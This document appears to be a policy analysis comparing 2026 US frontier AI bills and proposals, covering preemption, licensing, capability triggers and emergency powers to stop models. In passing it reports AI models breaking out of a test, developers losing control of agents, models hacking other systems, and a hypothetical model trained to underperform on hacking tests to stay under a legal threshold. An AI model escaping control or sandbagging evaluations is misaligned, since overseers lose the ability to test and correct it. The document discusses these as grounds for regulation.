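In late July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three tiers of duties. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes them.

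| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
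| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Let a government-licensed evaluator assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The word "and" in the upper two tiers leaves a gap. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI in three years but earned only $40 million would not need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's June framework avoided this by using "or".

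The July bill would have licensed evaluators but not models. Illinois's auditors mostly check whether a developer keeps its own promises, but the bill's evaluators would also have judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak standard. Suppose a model is expected to bring $60 billion in benefits but has a 2% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $40 billion, so an evaluator who simply compared the two figures would pass the model.

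The bill's incident rules were stronger than those in the state laws. They counted any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt or killed. They would probably have covered at least some of the summer's break-ins, depending on how officials defined control.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the July text "a visibility bill at heart", though one with a strong emergency power. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had criticised SB 53, still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

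The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Other AI bills were not moving much faster. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

By December Trahan had a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

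### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test it. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

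The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

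Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, even though they do not describe it as a licensing regime. One reason is that it would give the government control over what happens before release, which a licence needed only for release would not. CAISI could require developers to set and obey limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs that go into them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it prohibit fully automated AI research.

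Both bills would create these powers without a period of disclosure first. Their sponsors evidently think lawmakers know enough to authorise binding rules now and leave the details to an agency.

### Leaving room for the states

A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states demand more. States can then test stricter rules, and companies that dislike the differences between state rules have a reason to accept a stronger national law, as chemical companies did before 2016. The outline's sponsors also favor a floor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" and Maloy wants Utah to keep its own options.

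The July FRONTIER bill would have set a ceiling on state rules by barring states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. If Congress had passed it that month, California could not have widened its definition of a critical safety incident after Newsom's September order.

A floor's weakness is that it lets the duties multiply. A developer might have to report the same event to several governments, in different forms and by different deadlines. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill partly because it would replace this duplication with uniform standards. If the duplication became bad enough, Congress might later replace the floor with a ceiling.

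ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, proposes a compromise. A developer that obeys a federal rule would automatically satisfy a state rule, but only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. That would remove some duplicate paperwork without stopping states from going further. However, courts would have to decide whether a federal rule is protective enough. For example, Illinois requires developers to publish a summary of each audit, and it is unclear whether a more thorough but confidential federal inspection would protect people as well.

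### Letting an agency raise the standard

Congress can also let an agency strengthen the rules without a new law. Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would then have reviewed them every year. In the first year, the Under Secretary might require each developer to state which test results would stop a release. After reading the answers, the Under Secretary could set a limit that all developers must meet.

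The statute limits this power. An agency that Congress had authorised to set requirements for frameworks probably could not turn them into a licence on its own. Officials who dislike regulation could also write weak rules or none. ARI's blueprint would prevent an agency from lowering a standard it had already set, though the agency could change technical details if the public stayed equally safe. This would protect good rules but could make useless ones harder to repeal, since someone would have to show that repealing them was safe.

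The agency would also need staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created the Under Secretary's post without authorising money or special hiring powers, and gave it very little ability to charge fees. The new official might have spent much of the 180 days setting up the office. The EPA's backlog after 2016 suggests that an agency can fall behind when Congress gives it more work than its staff can handle.

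The July bill also let the agency raise the thresholds, including the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lower them. As developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing power, the agency would be unable to keep dangerous models from falling outside the law.

A capability trigger avoids this problem because it applies a rule when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. ARI's blueprint starts with a computing threshold but proposes that the regulator eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Each developer's framework would also have to specify which behaviours or test results require a response, and under what conditions development or release must stop.

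The main weakness is the test behind the trigger, which can go out of date as quickly as METR's time-horizon test did. Developers could also keep a model's score just below the threshold. If a law required a licence for any model that completes at least 70% of 200 fixed hacking tasks, a developer could train a capable model to fail 61 of them and score 69.5%.

It is safer for the statute to name the danger and let people who can later change the test choose it. The July bill would have required would-be evaluators to explain how they would keep their methods up to date, and required the government to revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This would work only if officials noticed that the methods were obsolete and had another evaluator to turn to.

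### Dates, expiry clauses and reports

A law can include later duties from the outset and set a date for each to take effect, as the EU did with REACH. A frontier AI law could require disclosure in its first year, notification before release in its second and a licence in its third. None of the current proposals appears to contain such a sequence. ARI's blueprint has three phases, but they only concern who inspects developers. The government would do all the inspections at first, then share the work with accredited evaluators once it had certified that there were enough good ones.

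The SAFE draft shows the risk of choosing dates in advance. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, and in that time the length of the tasks AI can do might increase many times over. Letting an agency bring a stage forward would reduce this problem, but the same power might let it postpone a stage under pressure from industry.

Expiry dates make Congress return to a subject. ARI's whole system would end nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part first. That is a long time in AI. In 2017, nine years before the blueprint appeared, OpenAI had not built its first GPT model. Expiry could also hurt the people who want stronger rules, because opponents could end the system just by preventing a vote. The mortgage disclosure law of 1975 lapsed briefly in this way.

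The effect of an expiry date depends on which part of a law expires. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years. If Congress had then done nothing, the states would have regained their powers, so companies that wanted uniform rules would have had to bargain for them. A disclosure law meant to lead to licensing could likewise make its protections for industry temporary and its duties permanent.

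Reports to the legislature are the mildest device. The July bill would have required that Congress receive every emergency order, along with a summary of the orders' use every six months. The Government Accountability Office would also have reported each year on whether the evaluators were independent of the AI industry. These reports would have helped Congress notice abuse or a shortage of good evaluators, but they would not have directly addressed whether the law's standards were high enough.

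Congress can also ignore a report. Auditors first suggested strengthening the EPA's powers over chemicals in 1994, and Congress didn't do it until 2016. Congress could make a report harder to ignore by requiring a committee hearing on it, or by letting a new standard take effect unless lawmakers voted against it, though a later Congress could repeal either rule.

### Stopping a model before the rules are ready

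An early emergency power covers the period when an agency is still collecting evidence and writing rules. The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only if the Secretary made a new finding of danger.

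The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore have protected Anthropic much better in June than export law did, though officials could still have claimed a different reason for their order.

ARI prefers a shorter order that would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, long before most of its other measures began. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate proposal by Representative Ted Lieu to let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

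Officials who get a power early may have to use it before they have good evidence. During SAFE's first 18 months, the Secretary could halt a model before most of the bill's standards and inspections were in place. The decision might look a lot like the one on Fable 5, although with a clearer legal basis. Lawmakers could help by funding CAISI's testers from the first day and requiring developers to answer the testers' questions.

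The word "imminent" is also a problem. It fits a model that criminals are already using to attack hospitals, but it fits less well when a company is slowly handing its research over to AI systems that nobody can supervise, because no particular day may look like an emergency. An emergency power can therefore supplement standards but is a poor replacement for them.

### The proposals compared

The table compares the five proposals by device. A blank cell means that Transformer's articles on the proposal mention no such device.

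| Device | Anthropic draft | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | No | No in July, yes in December | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standards by rule | No | For safety frameworks in July, but no binding safety standards in December | | Yes | Yes, and the agency cannot lower them |
| Capability trigger | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Similar in July | | Limits on how fast abilities grow | Danger thresholds in each framework |
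| Staged dates | | Rules in 180 days, frameworks in a year (July) | | Most measures after 18 months | Phases that depend on evaluators' capacity |
| Expiry date | | Only for emergency orders (July) | | | Nine years |
| Reports to Congress | | On emergency orders and evaluators (July) | | | Review before expiry |
| Power to stop a model | Only through a court | Commerce Department, for 45 or 90 days at a time (July) | No release without approval | Commerce Department, almost immediately | Government for 72 hours, then a court |
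| Who tests models | Self-certified evaluators | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government staff | Government staff, later with evaluators |

ARI's blueprint contains the most provisions for strengthening an early law, but it would not require a licence. MONITOR would require one immediately. The Anthropic draft has few such provisions and also stops the states from acting, so it would be the most likely of the five to stay as it is.

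### Pressure from both sides

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. The theory is that a rich developer frightens the public into demanding licences because its smaller rivals cannot afford them.

The argument has some force against licensing, since an approval process can delay a new competitor that has little money. Most of the current proposals reduce this danger by exempting small firms from the heavier duties. Anthropic's October draft also fits the theory badly, because it made it hard for any agency to block a model, while a company trying to burden its rivals would want strict rules and a powerful agency. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more worried about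 rules against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. That motive is also self-interested, but it leads to weaker regulation.

The libertarian objection that officials will use approval to punish their enemies applies most directly to MONITOR. President Trump might also veto any of the three current bills. Trump officials have sought a federal measure that overrides state AI rules, according to the Washington Examiner, while these bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so supporters would need many Republicans besides Maloy.

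Advocacy groups have pushed in the other direction. On 16 September twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent evaluations and a federal floor. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they warned that the companies' voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding standards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed disclosure rules with Dean Ball two years earlier, also signed it, so at least one early supporter of disclosure has backed stronger measures as well.

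### Why the bills became stronger

The dates offer some clues. Two features of the bills changed between June and December, and they changed at different times.

The power to suspend a model appeared first, in the July bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* presents it as an addition to the June draft. In the weeks between the draft and the bill, the government forced Fable 5 off the market and OpenAI's models broke out of a test. Either event could have influenced the sponsors. The OpenAI incident showed why someone might need to stop a model quickly, and the Fable 5 case showed what could happen when officials did so without a law written for that purpose.

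Preemption of state laws stayed in the proposals longer. In mid-September, after most of the break-ins had become public, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws. It also included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden state laws. The three bills that leave stronger state laws in place all came after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers.

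So incidents probably explain the new powers better than elections do. The elections may have helped to remove preemption, but the evidence for that is weaker. Members of both parties had attacked preemption since June, the outcry over Anthropic's draft came before the vote, and the SAFE sponsors may have chosen a federal floor well before they published their outline.

The sponsors' explanations suggest that the incidents prompted their proposals. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems, and Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited developers losing control of AI agents. None of them cited a report filed under SB 53. The September letter said that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what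 the models could do, although California's law had been in force for more than eight months.

So far, the state disclosure laws have influenced Congress more through their text and existence than through the information they collected. The July bill and Anthropic's draft both used California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the July bill's list of critical safety incidents closely follows California's. The state laws also gave companies a reason to seek a national law that would preempt the state ones.
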